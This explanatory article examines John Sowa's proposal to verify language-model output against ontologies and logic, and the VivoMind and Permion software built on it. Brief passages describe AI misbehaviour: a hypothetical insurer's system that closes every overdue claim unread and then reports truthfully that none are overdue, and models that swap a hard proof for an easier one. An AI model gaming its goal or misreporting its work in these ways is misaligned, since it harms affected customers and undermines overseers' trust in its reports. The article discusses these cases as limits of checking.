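# John F. Sowa's proposal to check language models with ontologies and logic, and the Permion systems

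## Sowa, ontologies and conceptual graphs

The computer scientist John F. Sowa holds that everything a large language model produces is a guess, which a computer should test by logical deduction from an ontology, a formal statement of what kinds of things exist in a subject and which rules they follow. According to the abstract of his February 2024 talk at Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2024 Foundations and Architectures* (2024), a system with a good ontology can detect and avoid "errors, hallucinations, and deliberate lies".

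John F. Sowa spent thirty years in research and development at IBM and has degrees in mathematics from MIT and Harvard and a doctorate in computer science from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, according to *John F. Sowa*, the biographical page on his site. He is best known for conceptual graphs, a way of writing logic as diagrams. He drew the first ones in 1968 for a term paper in Marvin Minsky's AI course at MIT, as he recalls in *Conceptual Graphs as a Universal Knowledge Representation* (Sowa, 1992). He first published them in 1976, in a paper on querying databases, and followed it with a book, *Conceptual Structures*, in 1984. He later edited a draft standard for the notation, which is now one of the three main dialects of Common Logic, an international standard for exchanging statements of logic.

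Arun K. Majumdar has worked with Sowa since 2000 and is the chief executive of Permion. VivoMind, the company where they worked until 2010, built purely symbolic software that reasoned over conceptual graphs. Permion adds language models to an extended version of that software. In *Permion technology and applications*, Sowa (2025) describes himself as a Permion Fellow, an advisory position that he says involves no day-to-day development. He also signed the slides of the 2024 talk as a Permion Fellow. He therefore has a stake in the method he recommends and in the Permion products he praises.

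### Language models and what they make up

A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it generate new text. Sowa (2024), in *ChatG)T is BS*, describes the output as text derived from probabilities, which are themselves derived from a mass of books, articles, notes and messages. Prediction involves no separate test of whether a sentence is true. The output is often true because the training text contains many true sentences, but a false sentence that resembles the training text can be just as fluent. Such false output is usually called a "hallucination".

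*Without Ontology LLMs are Clueless* (Sowa, 2024) gives the example of a lawyer who used a language model to look for precedents. The model generated an imaginary case with a citation that looked legitimate, and the opposing lawyer found that the citation was false.

*Grounding Large Language Models in Reality for Biomedical Information Extraction* (Caufield, 2025) reports that newer models fabricate less often but still do it, and that giving a model outside documents to draw on helps. Sowa's objection doesn't depend on fabrication being common, though. His slides give the examples of banks, whose results must be right to a fraction of a cent, and aircraft, which nobody would board if they had a 1% chance of crashing. In a June 2026 abstract that appears in *John Sowa and Arun Majumdar at the Ontology Summit* (Baclawski, 2026), he writes that even 99.9% accuracy "would be a disaster" for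 many uses in science, engineering and finance. If that is the requirement, no improvement in a model's guessing would meet it.

### What an ontology contains

A very small ontology might have the types Animate, Animal, Cat, Mouse, Rock, Act and Chase. It places Cat and Mouse under Animal, Animal under Animate, and Chase under Act, but leaves Rock outside Animate. *Conceptual Graph Standard*, a draft that Sowa edited (Sowa 2000), includes the rule that the agent of an act must be animate. With only these types and this rule, a program can accept "a cat is chasing a mouse" and reject "a rock is chasing a mouse".

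Whoever builds an ontology decides where each concept goes in it. Sowa and Majumdar (2003), in *Analogical Reasoning*, draw a hierarchy of statements with "an animate being is the agent of some act" at the top and a statement about a robot washing a truck below it. So in their ontology a robot counts as animate. Someone else might well put robots next to trucks, and then the rule that agents must be animate would reject the statement about the robot.

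Sowa also doesn't expect everyone to share one detailed ontology. In his 2024 slides, he explains that banks exchange messages in generic terms, but no two banks have identical detailed ontologies, so each must interpret and verify a message using its own account types. He wants the same approach for aircraft, where a generic word can need a different definition for each model of plane.

### Abduction, deduction and induction

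Sowa takes his account of reasoning from the American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who distinguished three kinds. The example of a lamp that won't light can illustrate all three.

Someone presses a switch, the lamp stays dark, and the person supposes that the bulb has blown. This is abduction, which means forming a hypothesis that would explain what happened. The hypothesis is an educated guess and could be wrong, since a faulty fuse or switch would explain the darkness equally well. Deduction then derives what must be true if the premises are true. If the bulb is the only fault, a sound new bulb will light in the same lamp. The person tries one, and it lights. After four bulbs from the same box have blown in this way, the person concludes that the box is a bad batch. This is induction, or generalizing from cases.

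Sowa uses "induction" a little more loosely. In the June 2026 abstracts, a separate step called evaluation first picks the best option, and induction then combines a result with previous knowledge. In the lamp example, evaluation means trying the new bulb and settling on an explanation.

Sowa has described the reasoning of language models in two ways. In *No difference between a data ontology and a world ontology*, Sowa (2023) maintains that language models by themselves can only do induction, by analogy, and can manage abduction or deduction only by finding examples in their vast memory. By February 2024 he was calling anything they find or generate an abduction. The two statements are compatible if the first is about how a model works and the second is about how far to trust its output. His proposal depends on the second. He and Majumdar repeated it a year later in the abstract of their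 talk for Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2025 Track 2* (2025), writing that abduction alone cannot evaluate the accuracy of its guesses.

Deduction does guarantee its conclusions, but only if the premises are true. Sowa and Majumdar retell an objection by Sextus Empiricus, a physician of the second century. Take the argument that every human is an animal and Socrates is human, so Socrates is an animal. The form is valid, but someone has to establish the first premise. If they have examined every human, then Socrates was among them and the argument is circular. If they haven't, the premise is uncertain. Sowa and Majumdar give the practical reply that a few scientists can work out a good theory by induction, and everyone else can apply it without going back over the cases. People who use an ontology likewise apply rules that its builders wrote down, and their conclusions are only as reliable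 as those rules.

### The cat Yojo

To deduce anything, a computer needs statements in an exact form. The standard form is first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", in which conclusions can be proved from premises. A conceptual graph is another way of writing the same logic. It has boxes for things and ovals for the relations that link them. Sowa's stock example is "The cat Yojo is chasing a mouse". When he types a graph instead of drawing it, square brackets stand for the boxes and round ones for the ovals:

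```
[Cat: Yojo] <- (Agnt) <- [Chase] -> (Thme) -> [Mouse]
```

There are three boxes: a cat with the name Yojo, a chase, and a mouse. A box without a name means that there is some thing of that type. Of the two relations, Agnt (agent) links the chase to whoever does the chasing, and Thme (theme) links it to whatever is being chased. Sowa and Majumdar give the matching formula in a compact notation. Written out in full, with ∃ for "there exists" and ∧ for "and", it is:

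```
∃x ∃y ∃z (Cat(x) ∧ Name(x,'Yojo') ∧ Chase(y) ∧ Agnt(y,x)
          ∧ Mouse(z) ∧ Thme(y,z))
```

In words, there is a cat x, a chase y and a mouse z such that x is named Yojo, x is the agent of y, and z is the theme of y.

Sowa represents a chase as a thing with its own box, whereas logic textbooks usually write something like chased(x,y). The reason he gives in the 1992 paper is that the textbook form has nowhere to attach an adverb such as "eagerly" and no systematic way to handle tense. With a box for the chase, an adverb is one more relation on that box.

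Now take a second statement, "A cat is chasing an animal":

```
[Cat] <- (Agnt) <- [Chase] -> (Thme) -> [Animal]

∃x ∃y ∃z (Cat(x) ∧ Chase(y) ∧ Agnt(y,x)
          ∧ Animal(z) ∧ Thme(y,z))
```

"The cat Yojo is chasing a mouse" implies "a cat is chasing an animal". The first step of the proof erases the name, so that [Cat: Yojo] becomes [Cat]; if Yojo is chasing a mouse, then some cat is. The second step replaces [Mouse] with [Animal], which the type hierarchy permits because it places Mouse under Animal. Sowa calls both steps "unrestrict". Each makes the statement more general, so neither can make a true statement false. The reverse inference fails because the cat might not be Yojo and the animal might not be a mouse.

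A program can do this by matching. It checks whether every box in the general graph matches a box of the same type or a subtype in the specific one, with the same relations between them. Here Cat matches Cat, Chase matches Chase and Animal matches Mouse, so the answer is yes. If somebody deletes the line that puts Mouse under Animal, the answer becomes no, because the program has no other information about mice.

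Graphs like these two express only "some" and "and". To express rules, conceptual graphs add negation, using a device that Peirce invented for his own diagrams in 1897. "If a cat is on a mat, then it is happy" becomes "it is false that a cat is on a mat and that the cat is not happy", which is drawn as one negated region inside another. A single negation also reverses the direction of inference. "No cat is chasing an animal" implies that Yojo isn't chasing a mouse, so the general statement implies the specific one.

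Peirce's rules of inference, which Sowa and Majumdar restate for conceptual graphs, are sound and complete for first-order logic. This means they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and they can prove everything that follows from the premises. With any proof method for full first-order logic, a systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may never stop if there is none. For simple graphs such as Yojo's, the matching always finishes.

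Sowa's proposal depends on this ability. If a program can turn a model's sentence into a graph, it can test whether the sentence follows from stored facts and rules or contradicts them.

### Common Logic and RDF

Conceptual graphs are one notation among several, and programs that use different ones need a way to exchange statements. That is the job of Common Logic, ISO/IEC 24707. It defines an abstract structure for logical statements and what they mean, independently of how anyone writes them, and then specifies three concrete notations. One is an interchange format for conceptual graphs, whose main purpose, according to Sowa, is to simplify translation to and from natural languages. Another looks like the programming language Lisp. Yojo's chase in the two of them, with the graph in the syntax of the 2000 draft, comes out roughly like this:

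```
[Chase *x] (Agnt ?x [Cat: Yojo]) (Thme ?x [Mouse])

(exists ((x Chase) (y Mouse))
   (and (Cat Yojo) (Agnt x Yojo) (Thme x y)))
```

Common Logic doesn't standardize vocabulary. Each organization can invent its own relations, so two that want to combine their data must first work out which of their terms correspond. In *Ontology Summit talk by Majumdar and Sowa*, Sowa (2026) reposted with approval James Lee Stakelum's review of a Permion demonstration. Stakelum considers the lack of a standard vocabulary Common Logic's main weakness. If every pair of organizations needs its own mapping, ten organizations need 45 mappings and a hundred need 4,950. The problem is real, although Stakelum is promoting a scheme with a fixed grammar as the cure, and the count applies only if the organizations don't agree on a common vocabulary to map to.

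Most ontologies on the web use a different pair of standards, RDF and OWL. RDF represents each fact as a subject, a predicate and an object, as in "Yojo – is a – cat". An ontology written in OWL defines the terms used in such facts, for instance by making Cat a subclass of Animal.

Three parts leave room for only two participants. Sowa's draft standard has the example "A person is between a rock and a hard place", where "between" links three things. In a conceptual graph it is a single oval with three lines. In RDF, somebody has to invent an extra item to stand for the situation and then attach each participant to it:

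```
situation1 – one side   – rock1
situation1 – other side – place1
situation1 – in between – person1
```

Simon Polovina replied to Sowa in the same thread with a paper written with help from Google's Gemini. His example is a purchase order, where one line can involve a vendor, a material, a quantity, a plant, a currency, a pricing condition and a tax code. Polovina argues that splitting such records into triples enlarges the database and slows queries, but he gives no measurements.

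The difference in logic probably matters more than the number of participants, however. Yojo's graph would split into triples with no loss, because it already treats the chase as an item in its own right and attaches two-place relations to it, as RDF does. But a set of plain triples is only a list of facts joined by "and", with no "not", "or" or "if". OWL restores some of these but covers only part of first-order logic, while Common Logic covers all of it. Sowa concludes that OWL and triple stores "should never be used for new systems", although newer systems can easily accept triples from old ones. Polovina also prefers conceptual graphs, but explains that companies choose RDF because it has ready-made parsers, mature databases and developers who already know it.

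## How the checking is meant to work, and where it can fail

In his February 2024 talk "Without Ontology, LLMs are Clueless", Sowa rates language models as excellent for translation, useful for search and unreliable when they generate new combinations. A plausible reason for this ranking is that a translation has an original to stay close to and someone who searches can open the document that turns up, while a new combination has no such text. Sowa still wants search results to be put through the same deductive test.

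Sowa considers 99% certainty unacceptable for banks and aircraft, and the argument is stronger when a job has many steps. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step it is about 90%, so roughly one calculation in ten still contains a mistake. Real errors aren't independent, and a model may catch some of its own, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

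By 2026 Sowa was emphasizing translation as the language model's job. In May 2025, *A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (Sowa, 2025) still described two jobs for language models at Permion, translation and educated guessing. The June 2026 abstract on the page for Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2026 Cognition* (2026) mentions mainly translation. The model maps conceptual graphs to and from natural language, and the symbolic software does the reasoning. The system can also use a model for searching, "but none is required". A model that only translates has less opportunity to invent a precedent, though it can still mistranslate one.

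### The reasoning cycle as a test

Sowa's cycle repeats four steps: abduction, deduction, evaluation and induction. He compares it to the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop that John Boyd devised to guide fighter pilots.

Abduction comes first. The model generates an answer in English, and a translation step turns the answer into a graph or formula, h. For deduction, a theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) starts from the ontology O and a set of stored facts D. It tries to prove h, and it also tries to prove "not h". Evaluation then sorts the claim by the result, where ⊢ means "prove":

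```
O and D ⊢ h         accept
O and D ⊢ not h     reject
neither             unknown
```

Induction adds an accepted claim to D so later proofs can use it. After a rejection, the program can send the reason back to the model for another attempt. Sowa (2024), in *Future directions for ontology*, recommends a system by Dean Allemang and Juan Sequeda that keeps repairing a model's output in this way until it agrees with an ontology and a database. In the same post, he asks for the third outcome, saying that a system should answer "I don't know" whenever it doesn't know.

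The test needs O and D to be consistent. Standard logic can prove anything from a contradiction, so if two stored facts contradict each other, the prover could accept any claim.

A checker also needs a policy for claims it can neither prove nor refute. A strict system would show users only what it has proved, while a lenient one would show everything it hasn't refuted. Sowa's request for "I don't know" suggests the strict policy. But according to a review by James Lee Stakelum that Sowa reposted, Sowa said at the June 2026 talk that a guess "might be rejected as false" if it is inconsistent with the ontology or a verified database. This doesn't settle what happens to a wrong guess that is consistent with both.

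### The invented precedent

Sowa gives the example of a lawyer whose language model made up a legal precedent. Suppose the invented case is called Hale v. Northern Air, and the model also generates a court and a year for it. An ontology of law might require every decision to have a court, a date and at least two parties. Hale v. Northern Air meets these requirements, so the ontology gives no grounds for rejecting it, and the answer is "unknown".

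To reject it, the program needs facts, and a rule about how complete they are:

```
O:  Every published decision of this court is in its register.
D:  The register (a complete list), without Hale v. Northern Air.
h:  This court published a decision called Hale v. Northern Air.
```

O and D now prove "not h", so the program rejects the claim. Without the rule in O, the missing entry would prove nothing, because the court might have published decisions that nobody entered. The program would then answer "unknown" again. If the case were real and the register listed it, O and D would prove h and the program would accept the claim.

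Suppose the register does list a real case, Ruiz v. Coastal Air, in which the court dismissed a claim because the passenger gave notice too late. The model cites it as a ruling that late notice does not bar a claim. If the program tests only whether the case exists, the citation passes. To catch the mistake, D would have to contain the court's decision in logical form, and someone would have to enter this for every case in the register. Without that information, a strict system would answer "unknown" about the ruling, and a lenient one would accept the citation.

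In July 2024, five months after the talk, Sowa acknowledged that an ontology can detect obvious hallucinations but can't, by itself, detect wrong details that fall in the right category. He added that a database is enough for simple factual questions, while more complex questions need deduction. By that standard, his best-known example needs only a database, since anyone who looked up Hale v. Northern Air in the register would have found the problem.

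### Errors in translation

The prover works only from a translation of the model's English sentence, and that translation can be wrong. For example, "The court did not hold the airline liable because the notice was late" could mean that the airline won because the notice was late, or that it lost for some other reason. If the program picks the wrong reading, it will produce a valid proof about the wrong claim.

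Sowa's remedy is to translate the formal version back into English so that the user can check it. Sowa (2025) describes how Wolfram's software turns a question into formal notation and, before running anything, restates it in controlled English, a restricted form of English in which every sentence has one exact formal meaning. He says Permion's systems do the same. In the airline example, the user might read "The court held that the airline is not liable. The reason is that the notice was late", and could object if that was the wrong reading. Because fixed rules produce the restatement, it should show a mistake in the formal version, whereas a restatement by a language model might hide it.

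This seems a good remedy for a person who asks one question and knows what they meant. It is weaker for a long model-generated text, where someone would have to compare hundreds of restatements with the original. Sowa concedes that errors are still possible but calls them "the fault of the human user", who may not understand the restatement. To a bank that paid out the wrong amount, the error would probably matter more than whose fault it was. Sowa suggests letting users ask further questions before they commit to an answer.

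Mathematicians face the same problem with Lean, a language in which people or models write proofs for a computer to check. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a model may replace the problem with an easier one and prove that instead. Lean will correctly accept the proof, even though the original problem remains unproved. One defence is to keep the formal statement short enough for people to read. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the example of an OpenAI result about the Riemann zeta function. The proof takes up a 199-page paper, but the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room to substitute an easier problem. Few claims about insurance or aircraft maintenance have standard definitions to use in this way.

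### Gaps in the ontology

A program can't refute a false claim if nobody has given it the rule or fact that the claim violates. Writing down everything by hand takes a great deal of work. Sowa reports Doug Lenat as saying that his Cyc project, which set out to do this for common-sense knowledge, had taken over a thousand person-years. In *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc* (2026), Sowa says that he and Majumdar have instead put more emphasis on deriving knowledge from existing sources. According to the abstract of their 2025 talk for Ontolog Forum, the cycle begins with a basic ontology, "which it revises and extends dynamically". Todd Schneider asked in the chat how large this "seed ontology" is, which is probably the main practical question. Sowa wrote in May 2025 that combining language models with ways to evaluate their results takes "a major amount of work", and that Permion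 could do it only because of a foundation from about a decade earlier.

Growing the ontology automatically creates another problem. Suppose a language model generates a rule from regulations that gives passengers 60 days to give notice, when the correct limit is 30. If the same model's output later includes the claim that a notice on day 45 was in time, the program will prove the claim from the faulty rule and accept it. The check is useful only if the ontology and the model are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Induction can make the problem worse, because a false claim added to D becomes a premise for others.

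A program could reduce this risk by recording where each statement came from and keeping unreviewed ones out of proofs. Stakelum's review criticizes Common Logic for giving verified facts and provisional guesses the same form, so that only a policy outside the logic separates them. That description is fair, but a policy may be enough if people enforce it. Having a person approve every new rule would restore most of the independence, but it would also bring back most of the work.

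Mapping also takes more work when organizations share data. Stakelum counts 4,950 mappings for 100 organizations, one for each pair. Sowa's design would need only 100, because each bank in his example maps only to the generic ontology.

A generic ontology doesn't remove the need for detailed ones. One bank's savings account may require 90 days' notice for withdrawals while another's pays out at once, and both banks may map their accounts to the generic type "deposit account". The claim that a customer can withdraw the money today is consistent with the generic ontology but false at the first bank. Only that bank's own detailed ontology would expose the error, and someone at each bank has to write one and keep it up to date.

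### How many errors might survive

No published figures fit this design exactly, so the following numbers are invented. A model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. The ontology and stored facts can refute 60% of the false ones, and translation succeeds 95% of the time. Under the lenient policy, the program catches 50 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 28.5 false claims, and about 21 survive. (This assumes that a false claim always gets through if the translation fails, and it ignores true claims that the program rejects by mistake.)

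Perfect translation would only reduce the number of surviving false claims to 20. If the ontology could refute 90% of false claims instead of 60%, about 7 would survive. With these numbers, gaps in the ontology let through far more false claims than bad translation does.

About 2% of the claims that users see would still be false. Sowa says that even 99.9% accuracy would be a disaster for many uses, so the lenient policy isn't good enough by his own standard. Under the strict policy, a false claim gets through only if a translation or a premise is wrong. But if the program can prove 40% of the 950 true claims, it would accept only 361 of them after translation errors and answer "unknown" to the other 589. A bank might accept that many "unknown" answers when checking payments, but most people asking general questions would go back to the unchecked model.

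### Searches that don't end

Even an ordinary rule can send a first-order prover into an endless search. Given one decision and the rule "every decision cites an earlier decision", a simple prover infers that an earlier one exists, then applies the rule to that one, and so on without end. Better programs detect many such loops, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide for every first-order formula whether it has a proof.

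In the July 2024 thread, Sowa called Gödel's theorem "irrelevant" for all practical purposes. The theorem shows that any consistent system of rules for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Sowa cited Lenat's report that nobody at Cyc had ever written an undecidable statement. David Poole objected in the same thread that Sowa had described the theorem wrongly, and that its central statement, "this statement cannot be proved", isn't very complex. Sowa replied that first-order logic has no way for a statement to refer to itself, but Poole had already explained that any logic that can represent arithmetic can represent such a statement. They agreed that restricting OWL to decidable questions gained little, since a decidable question can still take far too long to answer.

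In practice a developer would set a time limit and have the program answer "unknown" when it runs out. Under the strict policy, this loses some answers but lets no extra errors through. Under the lenient one, a false claim passes if the program can't refute it in time. First-order reasoning has no upper limit on the length of a search, so the problem remains even if, as Sowa said in the thread that Baclawski started, Common Logic doesn't go beyond the complexity of first-order reasoning.

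### True statements and bad aims

The test checks whether statements are true, but an AI system can do harm without making a false statement. Suppose an insurer tells a system to reduce its number of overdue claims, and the system closes them all unread. Its report that no claims are overdue is true, and the test would prove it from O and D. So the promise in Sowa's 2024 abstract to detect "deliberate lies" can only cover lies that are false statements, and a misleading selection of true statements would pass.

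Sowa's larger design does have a place for aims. In an April 2024 email, he assigned planning and coordination of the cycle to a "central executive", and said that much more research would be needed before anything deserved to be called artificial general intelligence. In the chat from the February talk, which Ontolog Forum published, Gary Berg-Cross remarked that a friendly central executive would have to align with some of "our" values, which leads into "the vague area of social concepts".

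One answer is to add rules of conduct to the ontology. With the rule "no one may close a claim before an adjuster has reviewed it", the program can test a planned action just as it tests a statement, and block the closures. This should work wherever an organization already has exact rules and reliable records. A rule like "treat customers fairly" is much harder to write in first-order logic. A system could also still look for harmful actions that no rule forbids.

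### The mathematical proofs of 2026

In the June 2026 abstract, Sowa and Majumdar claim that a language model can't do deduction and evaluation "unless a similar cognitive cycle can be found" somewhere on the web, which is a stronger claim than that models need checking. Their claim fitted the models of 2024 fairly well. In the July 2024 thread, James Davenport cited a *Financial Times* article in which ChatGPT solved well-known puzzles but failed when someone changed the names in them.

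Mathematical results from late 2026 are strong evidence against the claim. On October 6, OpenAI released AI solutions to 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that no fast algorithm can do it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, as saying that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced it with internal Claude models. These proofs can't have been on the web for a model to copy. Counterexamples, which would need less deduction to find,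 make up only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results by Leech and colleagues' count.

Sowa could reply, with some support, that the models adapted methods they had found. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a manifold with an object from ergodic theory. But Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative", and mathematicians often reuse tricks. The pattern of guessing, deducing and testing is also common on the web and in textbooks. If finding that pattern is enough to satisfy Sowa's condition, a model can always satisfy it, and his claim rules nothing out. If he means that a model must find a ready-made line of reasoning for the problem at hand, the new proofs refute his claim.

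Other evidence is more favourable to Sowa. Hitzler (2026), in *Some Advances in Neurosymbolic AI Related to Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, lists a 2025 paper, "Deep Deductive Reasoning is a Hard Deep Learning Problem", with negative results on getting neural networks to perform deduction. Later proofs showed, however, that this is not impossible.

The same proofs support Sowa's separate point that symbolic checking is valuable. Within four days of OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs. The Unique Games proof came with a Lean version, so a computer could check every step when, according to Aaronson, hardly any human had understood any of the results. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean proof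 of the generalized Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines. No one is going to check those by eye. Sowa wrote in August 2026 that symbolic methods must verify a model's mathematics wherever it has to be precise, and the leading AI companies had by then begun to do this.

Lean's task is easier than that of Sowa's prover, though. Lean only has to check a proof that the model supplies, not find one, and checking a finished proof always ends. Its premises are axioms and definitions that mathematicians have already agreed on, while an insurer or an airline would have to establish its own premises and keep them correct as contracts and aircraft change.

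## What VivoMind and Permion built

Sowa's evidence that software can check guesses outside mathematics comes from two companies, VivoMind and Permion. By his account, VivoMind was active from 2000 to 2010, years before there were fluent language models to check. Permion dates from 2018.

### The VivoMind Analogy Engine

Majumdar's main program at VivoMind looked for analogies by comparing conceptual graphs and pairing the parts that seemed to correspond, as the Structure Mapping Engine of Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner had done since 1989. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter had criticized the earlier program's "hand-coded rigid representations". If a person decides what goes into each description, much of the analogy may be there before the program starts. Sowa and Majumdar partly accepted this criticism in their 2003 paper. Their software built its own graphs from text,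 using the same basic operations it later used to compare them.

The engine gives each possible match a weight of evidence. When it compares labels, Cat with Cat gets the most weight, Cat with Animal less, Cat with Dog less still, and Cat with Tree very little. It can also ignore the labels and compare how the boxes connect. Two graphs with the same shape throughout then get the most weight, and large matching parts get more than small ones. The engine may merge neighbouring boxes to make two shapes fit, but this lowers the weight.

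Sowa and Majumdar tried the analogy engine on WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them, and asked for an analogy between a cat and a car. It paired eyes with headlights, paws with wheels, fur with paint, mouth with fuel cap, stomach with fuel tank, bowel with combustion chamber, and anus with exhaust pipe. The analogy isn't quite consistent, because it also pairs the cat's heart with the car's engine, and the combustion chamber is part of the engine but the bowel isn't part of the heart. Such an inconsistency is tolerable in a guess, and Sowa and Majumdar acknowledge that WordNet isn't precise enough for deduction.

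Theorem provers use unification, a strict form of matching that makes two structures identical. If the analogy engine allows only logically valid replacements, such as Animal for Mouse in the Yojo example, its matches become steps in a proof. The same algorithms could therefore both generate guesses and test them, although the paper reports running times only for analogies.

### Matching a database with a sentence

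Both comparisons can fail when two people describe the same thing differently. Sowa and Majumdar's example is a small pile of coloured blocks. Three pyramids, A, B and C, support a block D, which supports another pyramid, E. An English sentence can describe this pile, and so can a database with two tables, one listing the shape and colour of each object and the other listing which object supports which. The graph from the database has 15 boxes and 9 relations, while the graph from the sentence has 12 boxes and 11 relations. The two graphs have no type labels in common.

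For such cases the engine looks for rules that rewrite pieces of one graph as pieces of the other. It found two, which look roughly like this for pyramid A:

```
Database:  (Objects [Entity: A] [Shape: pyramid] [Color: red])
English:   [Pyramid: A] -> (Attr) -> [Red]

Database:  (Supports [Entity: A] [Entity: D])
English:   [Pyramid: A] <- (Inst) <- [Support] -> (Thme) -> [Block: D]
```

Attr links a thing to an attribute, and Inst (instrument) links the act of supporting to whatever does the supporting. A rule that works only once is no evidence that the graphs are related, since you can always invent a rule that turns one thing into another. The rule for shapes and colours works for all five objects, which would be very unlikely if the graphs were unrelated.

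This kind of comparison would be very useful to a checker, which has to match a model's English against databases that other people designed. If the sentence had wrongly called E green, the colour rule would presumably have worked for four objects and failed on the fifth, revealing the mistake. But the example is easy, because both descriptions are complete and cover the same five objects. Even so, the comparison took a few seconds, while the other two kinds take less than a millisecond on graphs of that size. Sowa and Majumdar normally use the slower method only for small parts that the faster ones can't match.

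### One second against 30 years

Sowa and Majumdar write that the faster methods take time proportional to N log N, where N is the number of nodes, while the Structure Mapping Engine takes time proportional to N cubed. For the 100,000 nodes of WordNet, they equate one second of the former with 30 years of the latter. The arithmetic, with logarithms to base 2, is:

```
N³ / (N log₂ N) = 10¹⁵ / (1.66 × 10⁶)
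                ≈ 6 × 10⁸ seconds
                ≈ 19 years
```

With natural logarithms the answer is about 28 years, so Sowa and Majumdar's figure is reasonable, though it assumes that both programs take the same time for each basic step. In practice, the comparison that matters most is with MAC/FAC, which Forbus's group had already built. MAC/FAC uses a quick search to pick out likely candidates and runs the slow program only on those. Sowa and Majumdar mention it but don't report how its speed compares with that of their own program.

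Finding the largest part that two arbitrary graphs share is NP-hard, so if the engine runs in N log N time as claimed, it presumably takes shortcuts or relies on its graphs being simple. This hardly matters for suggesting analogies, where a good match is enough even if it isn't the best. But in a checker, a missed match could make the program answer "unknown" to a claim it should accept.

### Forty years of business software

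The largest job in the 2003 paper was for a corporation with programs up to forty years old in daily use. Its documentation described how the programs were supposed to work, but nobody knew what errors and obsolete procedures were in the code. VivoMind's software analysed 100 megabytes of English, 1.5 million lines of COBOL (an old business programming language) and several hundred scripts that ran the programs and specified which files they used. The analogy engine and a parser called Intellitex translated every statement about files, data or processes into conceptual graphs.

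The computation took three weeks on a 750 MHz Pentium III. The results were an English glossary, specifications for a data dictionary, diagrams of how data moved through all the processes, and a set of inconsistencies between the documents and the programs. A hundred megabytes of English is roughly 17 million words, so one person working full-time at 250 words a minute would have needed about 28 weeks just to read it.

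The job resembles what Sowa now proposes for language models, because the software translated English into graphs and compared them with something exact, the COBOL code. The software had an advantage over a checker of legal or medical claims, because the COBOL itself determines what the programs do. It's hard to tell how well the software did, because Sowa and Majumdar don't report how many inconsistencies it found, how many were real, or how many it missed. They also don't name the corporation or any other method tried on the same files, and their source for the job is an article that Majumdar wrote with André LeClerc in 2002.

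In the chat from a talk by Sowa and Majumdar, David Eddy remarked that 1.5 million lines of code, the size of the job, "is NOT a big system" (Ontolog Forum, *Ontology Summit 2024 Fall Series Broader thoughts*, 2023).

### Reasoning from cases

Sowa and Majumdar expected analogy to be most useful in business, law and medicine, where general rules have many exceptions. They take an example from Ibn Taymiyya, a fourteenth-century legal scholar. The Koran prohibits grape wine but doesn't mention date wine. Grape wine is prohibited because it intoxicates, and date wine also intoxicates, so it is prohibited too.

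The conclusion depends on picking the right cause. Grape juice shares more ingredients with grape wine than date wine does, but it doesn't intoxicate. The analogy engine's weights measure only how closely two graphs match, so a person or a rule has to determine whether the matching parts are the ones that matter.

VivoMind also tried this kind of reasoning on oil and gas exploration, where geologists judge a new prospect partly by its resemblance to places they already know. In *Application of an Assisted, Analogical Reasoner to Exploration and Production*, Gary, Majumdar, Sowa and colleagues propose building graphs from an oil company's reports and databases and using the engine to search them for similar cases. They hoped this would make up for the loss of experienced geologists. Their abstract explains the method but includes no results, so it isn't evidence that the engine found better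 places to drill.

According to Sowa, VivoMind developed the applications in his slides for paying customers, which suggests that somebody found them useful. In August 2026 he called VivoMind's methods "vastly superior" to any logic based only on language models. He cited no test, and the proofs that language models produced later that year are far harder than anything in the 2003 paper.

### XVM and DSME

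Permion's two main products are XVM and DSME. The company calls XVM a virtual AI processor, which is software that acts like a chip with its own set of instructions. Developers write programs using those instructions, and XVM runs them on hardware ranging from laptops to supercomputers. DSME, or Digital Subject Matter Expert, is an application built on XVM. Permion describes it as a tool for analysts who must understand large amounts of information in several formats and languages. *Trustworthy, Secure, Scalable AI* (Majumdar, 2024) puts the development work at 150,000 hours, or about 75 person-years at 2,000 hours a year.

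Sowa describes the neural part of the design as language models and the symbolic part as an upgrade of VivoMind's 2010 system. According to Ontolog Forum's *Draft Summit Synthesis*, in 2023 the models summarized while the ontology restricted their responses. Majumdar told the forum the same year that conceptual graphs served as a "surrogate" model to drive the language model.

Majumdar's 2024 slides also list "Large Graph Models" next to large language models, without a definition. These models may be related to what he called scaffolding in the 2023 chat, a purely mathematical way to extract the structure of a text. It ranks terms by frequency and finds the "h-point", where a term's rank equals its count. If the 60th most common word in a report occurs 60 times, the h-point is 60. Words above this point tend to be ones like "the" and "of", and the rest carry more of the content. Further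 calculations identify groups of connected terms. Because the method needs no grammar or dictionary, Majumdar says it works for any language.

Scaffolding of this kind might show that "passenger", "notice" and "claim" belong together in an airline's documents, but it wouldn't show that a claim fails if the notice is late. When Dale Fitch asked whether Permion's logic was an ontology, Majumdar replied that the software induces the ontology and people also update it. He didn't mention how much of it people have to correct.

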